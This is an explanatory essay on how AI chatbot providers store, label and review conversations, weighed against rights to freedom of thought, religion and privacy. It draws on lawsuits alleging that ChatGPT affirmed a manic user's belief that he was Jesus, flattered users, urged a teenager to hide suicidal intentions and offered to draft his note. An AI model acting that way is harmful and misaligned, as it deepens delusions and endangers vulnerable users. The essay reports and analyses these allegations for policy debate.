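# Oversight Logs and Privacy in AI Conversations about Belief and Conscience

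## What an AI conversation log contains and who can read it

Many people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to talk about private matters, including illness, guilt and religious doubt. The companies that run these chatbots store much of what users write. A conversation log is the stored text of a conversation between a user and an AI system, along with its time and account details. Companies use these logs to run the service, detect danger, investigate failures and train new models. Courts and regulators can use them to hold a company to account.

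The same logs can show a person's beliefs or illnesses. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives such information extra protection as special category data. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a consumer chatbot, the controller is normally the provider.

People disagree about what providers should keep. Some want them to keep conversations, because without the text nobody can reliably detect danger or establish afterwards what went wrong. Others want providers not to record talk of belief and conscience, and cite the forum internum, the absolute right in human rights law to hold, change or keep private one's beliefs. A third group thinks oversight can work without anyone reading conversations, through automated checks, records of staff access and sealed processing, which runs conversations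 on hardware built so that the provider cannot read them.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped believing in God, still teach Sunday school, and no longer see the point of anything. The last remark may express despair, or only the loss of a faith that gave their life meaning.

The message reaches the provider with other data attached. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, lists the user's internet address, browser, device identifiers and general location, and the date and time of the request. The app then combines the new message, the earlier turns of the conversation and any stored facts about the user into an input for the language model, which generates a reply. The model itself keeps nothing, and the app around it stores anything that is remembered. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals'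 association IAPP, calls language models "stateless" for this reason.

That app may store more than the user sees. Chatbots often produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that logs may include these hidden steps. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "model thinking steps" among the data Google collects. A stored record of the Sunday school teacher's message could therefore include model-generated speculation about the teacher's state of mind that the teacher never read.

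Automated checks also scan the exchange. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a Grenoble law professor's comparison of five chatbot services, describes how Anthropic, the maker of Claude, does this. Versions of Claude trained as classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, monitor conversations in real time. Another program summarizes the interactions on a user's account to find patterns of abuse. A check can give a conversation a safety label, which is a mark or score such as "possible self-harm". The teacher's last remark might lead to a label, but the loss of faith alone should not.

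Afterwards the conversation appears in the user's chat history, which does not exactly match what the provider stores. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, but OpenAI may take up to 30 days to erase it from its systems. A file saved from the chat, such as a draft letter of resignation to the pastor, stays in a separate library until the user deletes it there too.

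Memory features allow information from one conversation to be used in later ones. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers, though users can turn the feature off or delete the relevant chat. Apps may store these memories in a condensed numerical form, which Zweifel-Keegan thinks makes personal information hard to remove. In Europe, OpenAI also uses past chats to choose advertisements for Free and Go users who consent to personalised ads.

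An employee or contractor of the provider may also read a user's conversation, a practice called human review. OpenAI says it does this to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user or fix a fault, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed, and Google gives a similar warning. Both warnings are in tension with people's use of these products to talk through a crisis of faith.

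Training is a separate use of conversation logs. Christakis found that all five services allow themselves some use of consumer chats for improvement unless the user changes a setting or picks a special mode. Providers may first remove names and other identifying details, a process called de-identification. Anthropic explains in *How long do you store my data?* that a deleted chat stays out of future training but remains part of runs already in progress and of models already trained.

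A legal hold can also prevent deletion by requiring a provider to preserve records for a court case or investigation. If OpenAI receives a lawful subpoena, for instance, it may keep the data for as long as the legal obligation lasts. It also keeps a record of each erasure request to show that it complied.

### Four records that people confuse

The conversation text is the most revealing part of the log. It contains the user's doubts, the reasons for them and often facts about other people, such as a spouse who does not know about the doubts. Sometimes a user's beliefs can only be inferred from context. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues searched shared chats for private information but left out religion, because people rarely state it directly and judging the hints is subjective. Any rule that treats talk of belief differently has the same problem, because a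 person or program must first recognise it.

Account details show who was speaking. They include a name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and the technical data sent with each message. They reveal that a person uses a chatbot, and when. If they are linked to the text of a conversation, they also attach a name to a confession that would otherwise be anonymous.

Providers try to break the link between a chat and its user before review. Google disconnects chats from the account before it sends them to outside reviewers. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic promises to separate chats from the user's ID before any review, though the passage is about chats that users let it use to improve Claude. The protection is partial because, as Christakis notes, names and unusual facts in a conversation can still identify the person. For example,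 a colleague could recognize a Sunday school teacher who mentions the town and the congregation.

Safety labels contain far less information than the conversation text, but they record a judgement. A score for possible self-harm contains none of the user's words, but it suggests something, rightly or wrongly, about their mental health. It can also outlast the text by years. In Christakis's example of a Claude conversation flagged in 2026, Anthropic could keep the text until 2028 and the score until 2033. The company keeps scores longer for operational reasons, such as checking whether a classifier has begun to flag conversations more often.

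How much a label reveals depends on its design. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system for business customers in which OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert, never the content. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), also from OpenAI, introduced a more detailed record for consumers. These "safety summaries" are short notes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time. In more than 4,000 of its own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could carry over into another conversation. A safety summary is closer to a case note than to a score, so anyone writing a rule that lets providers keep "labels"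 would have to decide whether it covers such notes.

The access log, known in health care as an audit trail, records who opened a conversation, when and for what stated reason, but not the conversation itself. OpenAI says that it monitors and logs all access to user content. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for business customers who previously had no data stored, gives more detail. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept these customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days. By default no employee can read them, and when an approved reviewer does, a tamper-proof log records it. Eligible organisations can obtain audit logs of access. Christakis found that consumers, by contrast, typically cannot find out whether anyone has selected a particular conversation for review.

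An access log mainly shows what staff did, but an entry that names a user and lists "self-harm investigation" as the reason for access also reveals information about that user.

### Retention and review rules in late 2026

A retention period is how long a provider keeps a record before deleting it. Christakis compared the published policies, help pages and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using documents collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. The comparison leaves out business accounts and chatbots embedded in other products, such as Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI. Christakis examined what the companies say they do and did not audit their systems.

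The table gives the current rules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the February findings for Grok and DeepSeek.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Temporary mode | What can last longer | When people may read chats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies, content banned for rule violations, data under a legal duty; no fixed limit stated | Abuse and security, support, legal matters, model improvement unless the user opts out | OpenAI |
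| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion | 72 hours | Reviewed chats: up to 3 years, even after the user deletes the original | Improvement while the "Keep Activity" setting is on; safety under any setting | Google |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 30 days | De-identified training copies: up to 5 years. Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Safety scores: up to 7 years. Feedback: 5 years | Improvement if the user allows it; safety, misuse and security incidents | Anthropic |
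| Grok | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | About 30 days | Data needed for legal, compliance or safety reasons; no separate period for reviewed chats | Improvement, security incidents, misuse, legal duties | Christakis |
| DeepSeek | No period in the comparison | None in the comparison | No clear period for reviewed chats | Security and operations, by authorised staff | Christakis |

Christakis reports that a user's choice about training at Anthropic also determines whether the company keeps their data for 30 days or five years. The difference is smaller under Anthropic's current wording. The 30 days start when a user deletes a chat. The five years apply to de-identified copies in the training pipeline, and only for chats the user starts or resumes after allowing training. A user who refuses training but never deletes a conversation about God still has it in their history years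 later. According to Christakis, deleting a conversation also overrides the five-year period.

Deletion is more limited at Google. Once a reviewer has seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, along with related data such as language, device type and location, even if the user deletes their other activity. Google disconnects this copy from the user's account, which hides the user's identity from the reviewer but also prevents the user from deleting the copy.

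Clicking a feedback button can change these periods. Christakis found that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI and xAI, the company behind Grok, train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years. If a Gemini user who has turned off Keep Activity sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats along with it and may keep them for up to three years. Someone rating an answer about their doubts is unlikely to expect this.

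Temporary chat modes shorten the time a conversation is stored, but they don't prevent storage. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these chats stay out of the user's history and are not used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In the personalised version, ChatGPT can still use existing memories. The unpersonalised version turns memories off, though ChatGPT may still use limited safety information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describes a mode that neither uses Claude's memory nor adds to it, with a default retention period of 30 days. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, the shortest period of the three, but its human reviewers may read them during that time to protect the company, its users or the public.

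## The case for keeping conversations

Company safety teams, regulators and bereaved families have five reasons to want providers to keep conversations: to stop harm in progress, spot patterns across chats, investigate an incident, correct the model, and prove in court what the system said. Court proof can require keeping the full text for years, while stopping harm in progress may not require storing any text.

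### Michael Lines's suit against OpenAI

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 July 2026. He alleges that during his manic episode in early 2025, ChatGPT affirmed his belief that he was Jesus. His lawyers built the case on his conversation log, which they quote at length in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but no court has yet tested their account.

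By that account, Lines was not religious, but over the winter he began asking ChatGPT about scripture and Mormon doctrine. On 1 March he wrote that he believed he was "the son of man" but could not really believe it, that he felt lost and alone, and that he worried he was in "a crazy delusion". GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered that this might be a "divine calling" and that doubt was "part of the journey". By 23 March it was writing as Jesus, and when Lines told it that day that he wanted to come home, it replied, "Then come." He attempted suicide at the end of the month and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

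In a September 2026 commentary, *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, Brinsa reports that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaint. The company had not yet answered the specific allegations. It is still unclear whether ChatGPT caused the suicide attempt and whether OpenAI could have foreseen it.

### What each purpose requires

A provider may not need to store conversations to stop harm in progress. Lines's lawyers say OpenAI's moderation software scores each message on arrival for several kinds of risk and triggers a response when a score passes a threshold. The software needs the message and the earlier turns only while the conversation lasts. The app can then show a crisis line or change the reply, and the provider could discard the text afterwards. If a person must decide what to do, the provider has to keep the text a little longer.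 The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy, but was exploring emergency contacts for teenagers. A reviewer deciding whether to alert such a contact would need the conversation for hours or days. Google's 72-hour limit for temporary chats would usually leave enough time.

A provider often can't recognise a developing episode from one conversation. On 16 February Lines asked whether the Mormon canon calls Christ the son of man, which is an ordinary question. Two weeks later he applied the title to himself. His lawyers argue that OpenAI should have flagged a user who had disclosed bipolar disorder and then made grandiose claims for several weeks. They also cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. To notice a change like this, a provider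 needs some record of earlier chats, but dated safety labels or brief notes might be enough. It would need to keep them for weeks or a few months, about as long as such an episode takes to develop.

Studying patterns across many users requires even less information about each person. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Lines's lawyers put the first figure at about 800,000, which is too high. A company can keep such counts indefinitely without keeping the conversations behind them, but somebody still has to read a sample of chats to check that the labels are right.

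Investigating an incident takes much more information. An investigator needs the full text in order, with timestamps, and also material that the user never saw. This includes the model version, the instructions and stored memories that the app added to each message, the safety labels, and any staff decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to ban the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without alerting Canadian police. Lines's lawyers claim, for example, that ChatGPT's memory feature built a "psychiatric profile" of him and used it to keep him engaged. An investigator could not settle that claim from the visible chat, which does not include everything the app fed into the model.

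Dates can also rule out an explanation. In late April 2025 OpenAI released and soon withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too readily. Lines's lawyers quote the company's admission about that version. But Brinsa points out that his worst exchanges took place in March, so the April update cannot have caused them, which nobody could have established without a dated log.

These records have to be kept until someone knows there is something to investigate. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that Lines needed six months before he was ready to read his logs. His ordinary chats were still available, but temporary ones could have been deleted after 30 days. A retention period that serves investigations therefore has to last at least several months, and probably a year.

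Developers need examples of bad replies to correct a model and to check that later models do not repeat the mistake. On 30 October 2025, three days after OpenAI described improvements in how ChatGPT handles distress, Lines asked it to let him "speak with the I AM". ChatGPT answered that it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being". This suggests that the behaviour was correctable. His lawyers treat the answer as proof that OpenAI could have prevented the earlier replies, but a fix available in October may not have existed in March.

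Such examples stay useful as long as a company keeps releasing new models, which may be years. Clinicians can write fictional ones, or staff can take a real chat, remove the names and change the details. But real chats contain failures that nobody would think to invent. In one of Lines's exchanges, GPT-4o allegedly raised the possibility that institutions such as American Express, which had told him it was recording his call, were reacting to something divine in him.

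### Raine v. OpenAI and proof in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. Their lawyers at Edelson PC quote his conversations with ChatGPT in the *First Amended Complaint*, sometimes giving the time to the minute. They allege that the chatbot urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They also cite OpenAI's safety labels. According to Tech Policy Press, the suit states that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The labels support the claim that OpenAI had warning, but the family needs the text of the conversations to argue about what ChatGPT did after a warning.

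OpenAI relies on the same log. It told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. Both sides can find passages that help them, so the court needs the complete conversation, because extracts would favour whoever chose them.

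Courts also need conversation records for a long time. Lines sued 15 months after the events, and California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury, with extra time for those injured as children. The proceedings then add years. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits in February 2026 and paused them all until a trial judge took over. In their petition for a joint proceeding, lawyers for several of the families predicted having to search "terabytes of electronically stored data". In August the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

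Public authorities bring cases too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. A family may be able to open a relative's account, but a state usually has to get users' chats from the company, under a court order if necessary.

Courts' need for old records doesn't by itself justify keeping everybody's conversations for five or ten years. Once a dispute begins, a legal hold can preserve the records of the people involved while other users' chats expire on schedule. But a hold cannot restore text that the provider has already deleted, so records can be lost between the harm and the first complaint. For Lines, that period lasted more than a year.

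### Why talk of belief is not an obvious exception

Keeping most chats but leaving out those about religion or conscience would have removed the evidence in Lines's case. His claim depends on the messages about being the son of man, and a safety check would have had to detect those same messages.

His lawyers go further, citing research that found religious delusions in about 15% to 33% of manic episodes among people with bipolar disorder. They argue that "abnormal religious preoccupation", together with other signs of distress, called for immediate intervention. The statistic supports this argument less than it seems to, because it measures how often mania involves religion. A safety team would need to know how often intense religious talk involves mania, and that share is presumably far smaller, because so many healthy people pray, fast or feel called to something. If a provider treated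 preoccupation with God as a symptom, it would attach mental health labels to many devout users. The case for intervention therefore has to rest mostly on the other signs of distress, which in Lines's case were a diagnosis he had disclosed, his own fear that he was deluded, and later his talk of dying.

Other suits also mix belief with danger:

- Adam Raine asked ChatGPT how to categorise his philosophy of life, since he saw life as meaningless. It explained absurdism and existential nihilism. The GDPR protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, so an exemption modelled on it could cover this exchange.
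- Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, found the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. He says the chatbot led Mathias, who was religious, to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer.
- A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, "often couched with spiritual guidance", and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The case appears in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

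A filter could hardly remove the belief from these conversations and leave the rest intact. The pastor's case is the clearest, because the religious language may be part of why he trusted the advice.

Lawsuits are a skewed sample, however, because they involve conversations that ended badly. We can't learn from them how many people talked to a chatbot about God and came away unharmed or better off. These cases show that talk of belief is sometimes essential evidence, but not that providers should store all of it.

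### What the law requires providers to record

The best-known logging duties are in the European Union's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such a system in their work. For most systems, these articles do not list what each log entry must contain, and they do not expressly require the full text of every conversation.

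They also rarely apply to chatbots. The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI intended for listed uses such as hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and policing. An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside it, even if people talk to it about God or despair. A therapy app that counts as a medical device could be covered, as could a system for prioritizing emergency patients.

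The duties have not started yet either. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in 2026 by adopting amendments that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The provider must then investigate, without first altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, to track, document and report serious incidents. Neither article sets a retention period for conversations, though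 the investigation Article 73 requires would make little progress without any record.

American companion-chatbot laws apply more directly to ordinary conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers any AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on that protocol and the number of times they referred users to a crisis service. New York also requires operators to detect and address suicidal ideation but defines companion chatbots more narrowly. An Oregon bill that reached the Senate floor in February 2026 would require operators to interrupt the conversation when a chatbot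 detects suicidal ideation and to report crisis referrals to the state health authority, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

An operator could produce the Californian figure by counting each referral as it happens, and the statute bars identifying details from the report. A regulator who doubted the figure would want to inspect some of the conversations behind it, but the reporting duty does not require a company to keep them. The legal case for storing full conversations is therefore weaker than the practical one.

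### Who benefits from the logs

Critics object that logs serve the company more than the user, because the provider holds them, decides who may see them, and can use them for training or to defend itself. OpenAI has declined to provide Stein-Erik Soelberg's full chat history, according to a lawsuit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The suit alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, that others were targeting him because of his "divine powers". Fortune (2025) reported that the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of the killing. People also sue companies for recording them. Baker Botts counted two lawsuits in 2021, and 30 in 2025, that treated website chatbots as unlawful wiretaps.

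The reply is that deletion can also destroy a victim's evidence, and that this hurts the victim more than the company. A company that deletes a conversation still has its design documents, its test results and the engineers who built the product. Without the log, Lines would have had only his memories of a manic episode to set against them. Families also depend on the text. Good Morning America reported that the mother of Jacob Irwin, another plaintiff, asked ChatGPT for a "self-assessment of what went wrong" with her son. The answer is weak evidence because the model could work only from the text it was given, but without a stored conversation she would have had nothing to ask about.

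Families may also want more of the record made public than the company does. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's conversations under seal, partly for privacy, but his family then chose to keep only part of them sealed.

This reply justifies keeping conversations as evidence, but not letting the provider use them for other purposes. Lines separates the two in his suit, which depends on his log but asks the court to order the deletion of models and training data built from his conversations and those of other vulnerable users. Giving users a copy of their chats would shift some of the control to them, but someone in a manic episode is unlikely to save one, and someone who has died cannot.

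## The case for leaving belief and conscience unrecorded

The case for leaving conversations about belief and conscience unrecorded starts with people who tell a chatbot about a religious doubt, most of whom never end up in a lawsuit. It rests on two claims. The legal claim is that nobody should have to reveal what they believe, which is strong against governments and weaker against companies. The practical claim is that people think and ask less freely when someone may be reading, which is plausible, though little of the evidence for it comes from chatbots.

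### Why the inner right has no limits

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and Article 10 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights do so in similar words. All three cover both the inner freedom to hold or change a belief and the freedom to express it through worship, teaching, practice and observance. The Sunday school teacher's loss of faith falls under the inner freedom, and the teaching falls under the freedom to express a belief.

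States may limit only the outward expression of belief. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions only on the freedom to "manifest" a religion or belief, and only when the law prescribes them and a democratic society needs them for public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. The ICCPR also allows limits only on manifestation, and its Article 4 forbids states from suspending the right even in a public emergency. The EU Charter has a general clause on limits, but it gives rights taken from the Convention the same meaning and scope as they have there.

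The law limits religious acts but not beliefs because limits exist to protect people from what others do. A parent who refuses a blood transfusion for a child on religious grounds puts the child at risk, so a court can weigh that risk against the parent's freedom. A belief that stays in someone's head harms nobody. Coercing belief also fails, because a government can make people recite a creed but cannot make them believe it.

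### The right not to reveal a belief

The inner right includes a right to keep quiet about one's beliefs. In November 2005 Theodoros Alexandridis, a newly appointed lawyer, went to an Athens court to take his professional oath. By his account, the presiding judge asked him to put his right hand on the Gospel. He told her that he was not an Orthodox Christian and wanted to make a solemn declaration instead, and she agreed. But the court officially recorded, on a standard form, that he had sworn on the Gospel.

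In *Affaire Alexandridis c. Grèce* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece because its procedure for swearing in lawyers presumed that they were Orthodox, so anyone who was not had to say so. Alexandridis was allowed to make a solemn declaration instead of the religious oath, but the court found that making him reveal part of his beliefs violated his freedom of religion. It added that a state may not make people act in a way that lets others infer what they believe. Conversations with chatbots can allow similar inferences, because a user who never names a religion may still ask about fasting, or how to tell a parent that they no longer pray.

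Sinan Işık belonged to Turkey's Alevi religious community, but his identity card gave his religion as Islam. In 2004 he asked a court in İzmir to change the entry to "Alevi". The court rejected his request after consulting the state's Directorate of Religious Affairs, which classed the Alevi faith as an interpretation of Islam. A 2006 law let citizens leave the religion box blank, but the European Court of Human Rights still ruled against Turkey by six votes to one in *Case of Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010).

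The majority placed the right not to disclose one's religion within the forum internum. They objected to having a religion box on identity cards, whether filling it in was obligatory or optional. They reasoned that a blank box stands out among filled ones, and that citizens who ask for a blank have already revealed something about their attitude to religion. Judge Cabral Barreto dissented because an Alevi, a Christian and an atheist could all make that request without telling the authorities what they believed. Even so, he saw no reason for an identity card to mention religion.

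The majority's reasoning counts against any special exemption for religious conversations. A provider that marks chats about faith to delete them, and then keeps the mark, has created its own religion box. A "do not record my religious chats" setting has a similar flaw, because turning it on singles out the user. Applying the same rule to every conversation avoids both problems.

The right to silence may also be less absolute than the judges in *Işık* implied. Four months later the same court ruled for Greek witnesses and complainants who had to say they were not Orthodox to avoid an oath on the Bible. *Dimitras e altri c. Grecia*, Law and Pluralism's entry on the ruling in a university database of case law, reports that the judges found an interference with religious freedom and noted that Greek law prescribed it. Checking whether the law prescribes an interference is the first step in the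 test for rights that a state may limit, and a court would not need that step if no limit were ever allowed.

### Whether a chat counts as thought

A typed message is harder to call part of a user's inner life than an unexpressed thought. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, addressed this problem in *Freedom of thought*, a report to the General Assembly. Shaheed (2021) proposed four possible elements of the right to freedom of thought: freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, freedom from improper alteration of them, and conditions in which people can think freely. He found that international law does not define "thought". Some of the people he consulted would include diaries, search histories and the contents of a phone, arguing that people do part of their thinking with such tools.

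A conversation with a chatbot fits that theory well. The Sunday school teacher might type "I don't believe any of this" partly to find out whether it is true. But if the stored sentence counted as thought, its protection would be absolute, so a safety team could not read it to prevent a death and a family could not use it in court. Shaheed warned that absolute protection would cause complications in the justice system, and left the question open. He pointed out that the right to privacy already gives such records qualified protection. Qualified protection depends on weighing interests, so opponents of logging still have to show that the harm to privacy outweighs the benefits of a record.

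Freedom from improper alteration of thought can even be a reason to keep records. Shaheed suggests distinguishing manipulation from ordinary persuasion by asking whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, how unequal the power was and whether harm followed. In Michael Lines's case, nobody could answer those questions without the chatbot's replies. Storing only the replies would do little to protect the user's privacy, because chatbots often restate a person's doubts before responding to them.

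Another objection, which is largely correct, is that human rights treaties bind states, so OpenAI cannot violate Article 9 in the way Greece did. But states must also protect people from private parties. In *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the Strasbourg court held that Britain had failed to protect an employee of British Airways, a private company, who wanted to wear a visible cross at work. That case concerned outward expression, and no court has made a comparable ruling that a chatbot log violates inner freedom. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights themselves, but the principles are not legally binding. In Europe, the GDPR gives users rights they can enforce against the provider.

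The treaties apply directly when a government requires a provider to keep conversations or hand them over. A state that may not ask a lawyer about his religion should not be able to get the answer from his conversations with a chatbot. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a company breaches an absolute right simply by keeping a log, but the treaties still limit what governments may demand from that company.

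### Neil Richards and intellectual privacy

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in a 2008 article and a 2015 book, both called *Intellectual Privacy*, that people need protection from surveillance and interference while they read, think and talk with those they trust. His argument applies to companies as well as governments. New and unpopular ideas usually start out half-formed, and people who expect an audience tend to drop them early in favor of conventional ones. Free speech law protects opinions once people voice them, but it doesn't help people who were afraid to explore an idea to begin with.

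Richards uses the public library as one model, where librarians have a long professional tradition of keeping borrowers' reading confidential. The comparison suggests that conversations with chatbots need at least as much protection. A loan record shows that the Sunday school teacher borrowed a book about atheism, while a conversation log also includes which argument persuaded the teacher, what the teacher said to a spouse, and perhaps a sentence the teacher took back ten minutes later.

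A library book, however, does not reply to its reader, and anyone else can inspect its text. ChatGPT generated its replies to Lines for him alone. If such a conversation is private, a commercial product may be malfunctioning in a way nobody else can see. Richards's argument is therefore a good reason to keep other people out of the conversation, but a weaker reason to leave the chatbot unchecked.

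### What confession and therapy have in common with a chatbot

Priests and therapists hear much of what people now tell chatbots, and both have strict duties of confidentiality. Catholic canon law forbids a priest to betray a penitent in any way or for any reason, and one who does so directly is automatically excommunicated. He also may not use what he has heard to the penitent's disadvantage, even when there is no risk of revealing it. This rule, known as the seal of confession, exists partly because Catholics must name their serious sins to receive absolution, and fear of exposure would keep them away from confession.

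All American states recognise some form of clergy privilege, which keeps confidential spiritual conversations out of court. It encourages people to speak openly and saves clergy from choosing between being punished by the state and breaching their religious duty. States disagree about its limits, especially over child abuse. In 2025 Washington State passed a law requiring clergy to report abuse even if they learned of it in confession, but a federal judge blocked the part covering confession before it took effect.

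The privilege for therapists rests mainly on the need for candour. In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen, and his family sued. After the shooting, Redmond attended about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker, and the family's lawyers wanted the notes. When Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, the trial judge told the jury it could presume the notes were unfavourable to her. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

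In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that federal law protected a patient's therapy sessions from disclosure in court. Justice Stevens wrote that therapy depends on "an atmosphere of confidence and trust". He also argued that the privilege would hide little evidence, because without it patients who expected a lawsuit would say less and much of the evidence would never exist. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that people also get valuable advice from their mothers, yet the law recognises no privilege for those conversations.

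Stevens's point weakens part of the case for keeping chatbot logs. Investigators find logs useful because users speak freely, but users might stop if they learn that investigators may read the logs. Candour also matters with chatbots because someone who hides a suicidal thought from one is less likely to get a useful answer.

The other reasons apply less well to chatbots. No employee of a chatbot company faces excommunication for revealing a chat, so the listener has no religious conscience to protect. A chatbot also lacks a therapist's professional training, personal duties to the patient and licence to lose, and the company behind it can rewrite its privacy policy. These are reasons to trust the company with less information, but also to supervise it more closely. Whether courts should recognise a privilege for AI chats is a separate question, and a privilege would not stop the company's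 staff from reading them.

Confession and therapy also support different rules on storage. A confession leaves no record. Therapists usually keep notes, and the court in *Jaffee* protected those notes without suggesting that the social worker was wrong to write them. It also expected the privilege to give way if a therapist could prevent serious harm only by disclosing what a patient had said. Comparing a chatbot to a therapist therefore supports keeping a well-protected record with an exception for emergencies. Only the comparison with confession supports keeping no record, but a priest can at least judge whether the person in front of him needs help.

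Companies could easily copy one part of the seal of confession, the ban on using what a person confides against them. A provider could keep a conversation briefly for safety and still never use it for advertising.

### Whether users choose to disclose

Defenders of logging have a good argument that it does not compel anyone to disclose their beliefs. Alexandridis had to speak up to practise law, and Işık had to carry his card, but a chatbot user who doesn't want to talk about God can close the app. That freedom is a weak reason to deny users confidentiality, though, because patients and penitents also choose to speak, and their choice does not entitle the listener to repeat what they say. People disclose things for a purpose, such as getting advice, and agreeing to that purpose does not mean agreeing to years of storage.

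To make a real choice, people also need some idea of what happens to their conversations. In August and September 2024, for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least monthly. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people already worried about it.

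Seven of the 21 participants believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the US law on medical records, protected their chats. HIPAA covers health-care providers, insurers and their business partners, so it does not apply to most chatbots. Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote, and 13 never read privacy policies, so many chose to talk without knowing the terms.

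### How people behave when someone may be watching

Ten of the 21 participants tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out or disguising details. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. Another left out names and exact dates. The other eleven took no precautions. Some of them trusted the company, and five thought protecting themselves was pointless. Seven said immediate relief mattered more to them than a distant risk. Although 13 participants worried that employers, insurers or others might see their chats, none wanted to stop using the chatbot.

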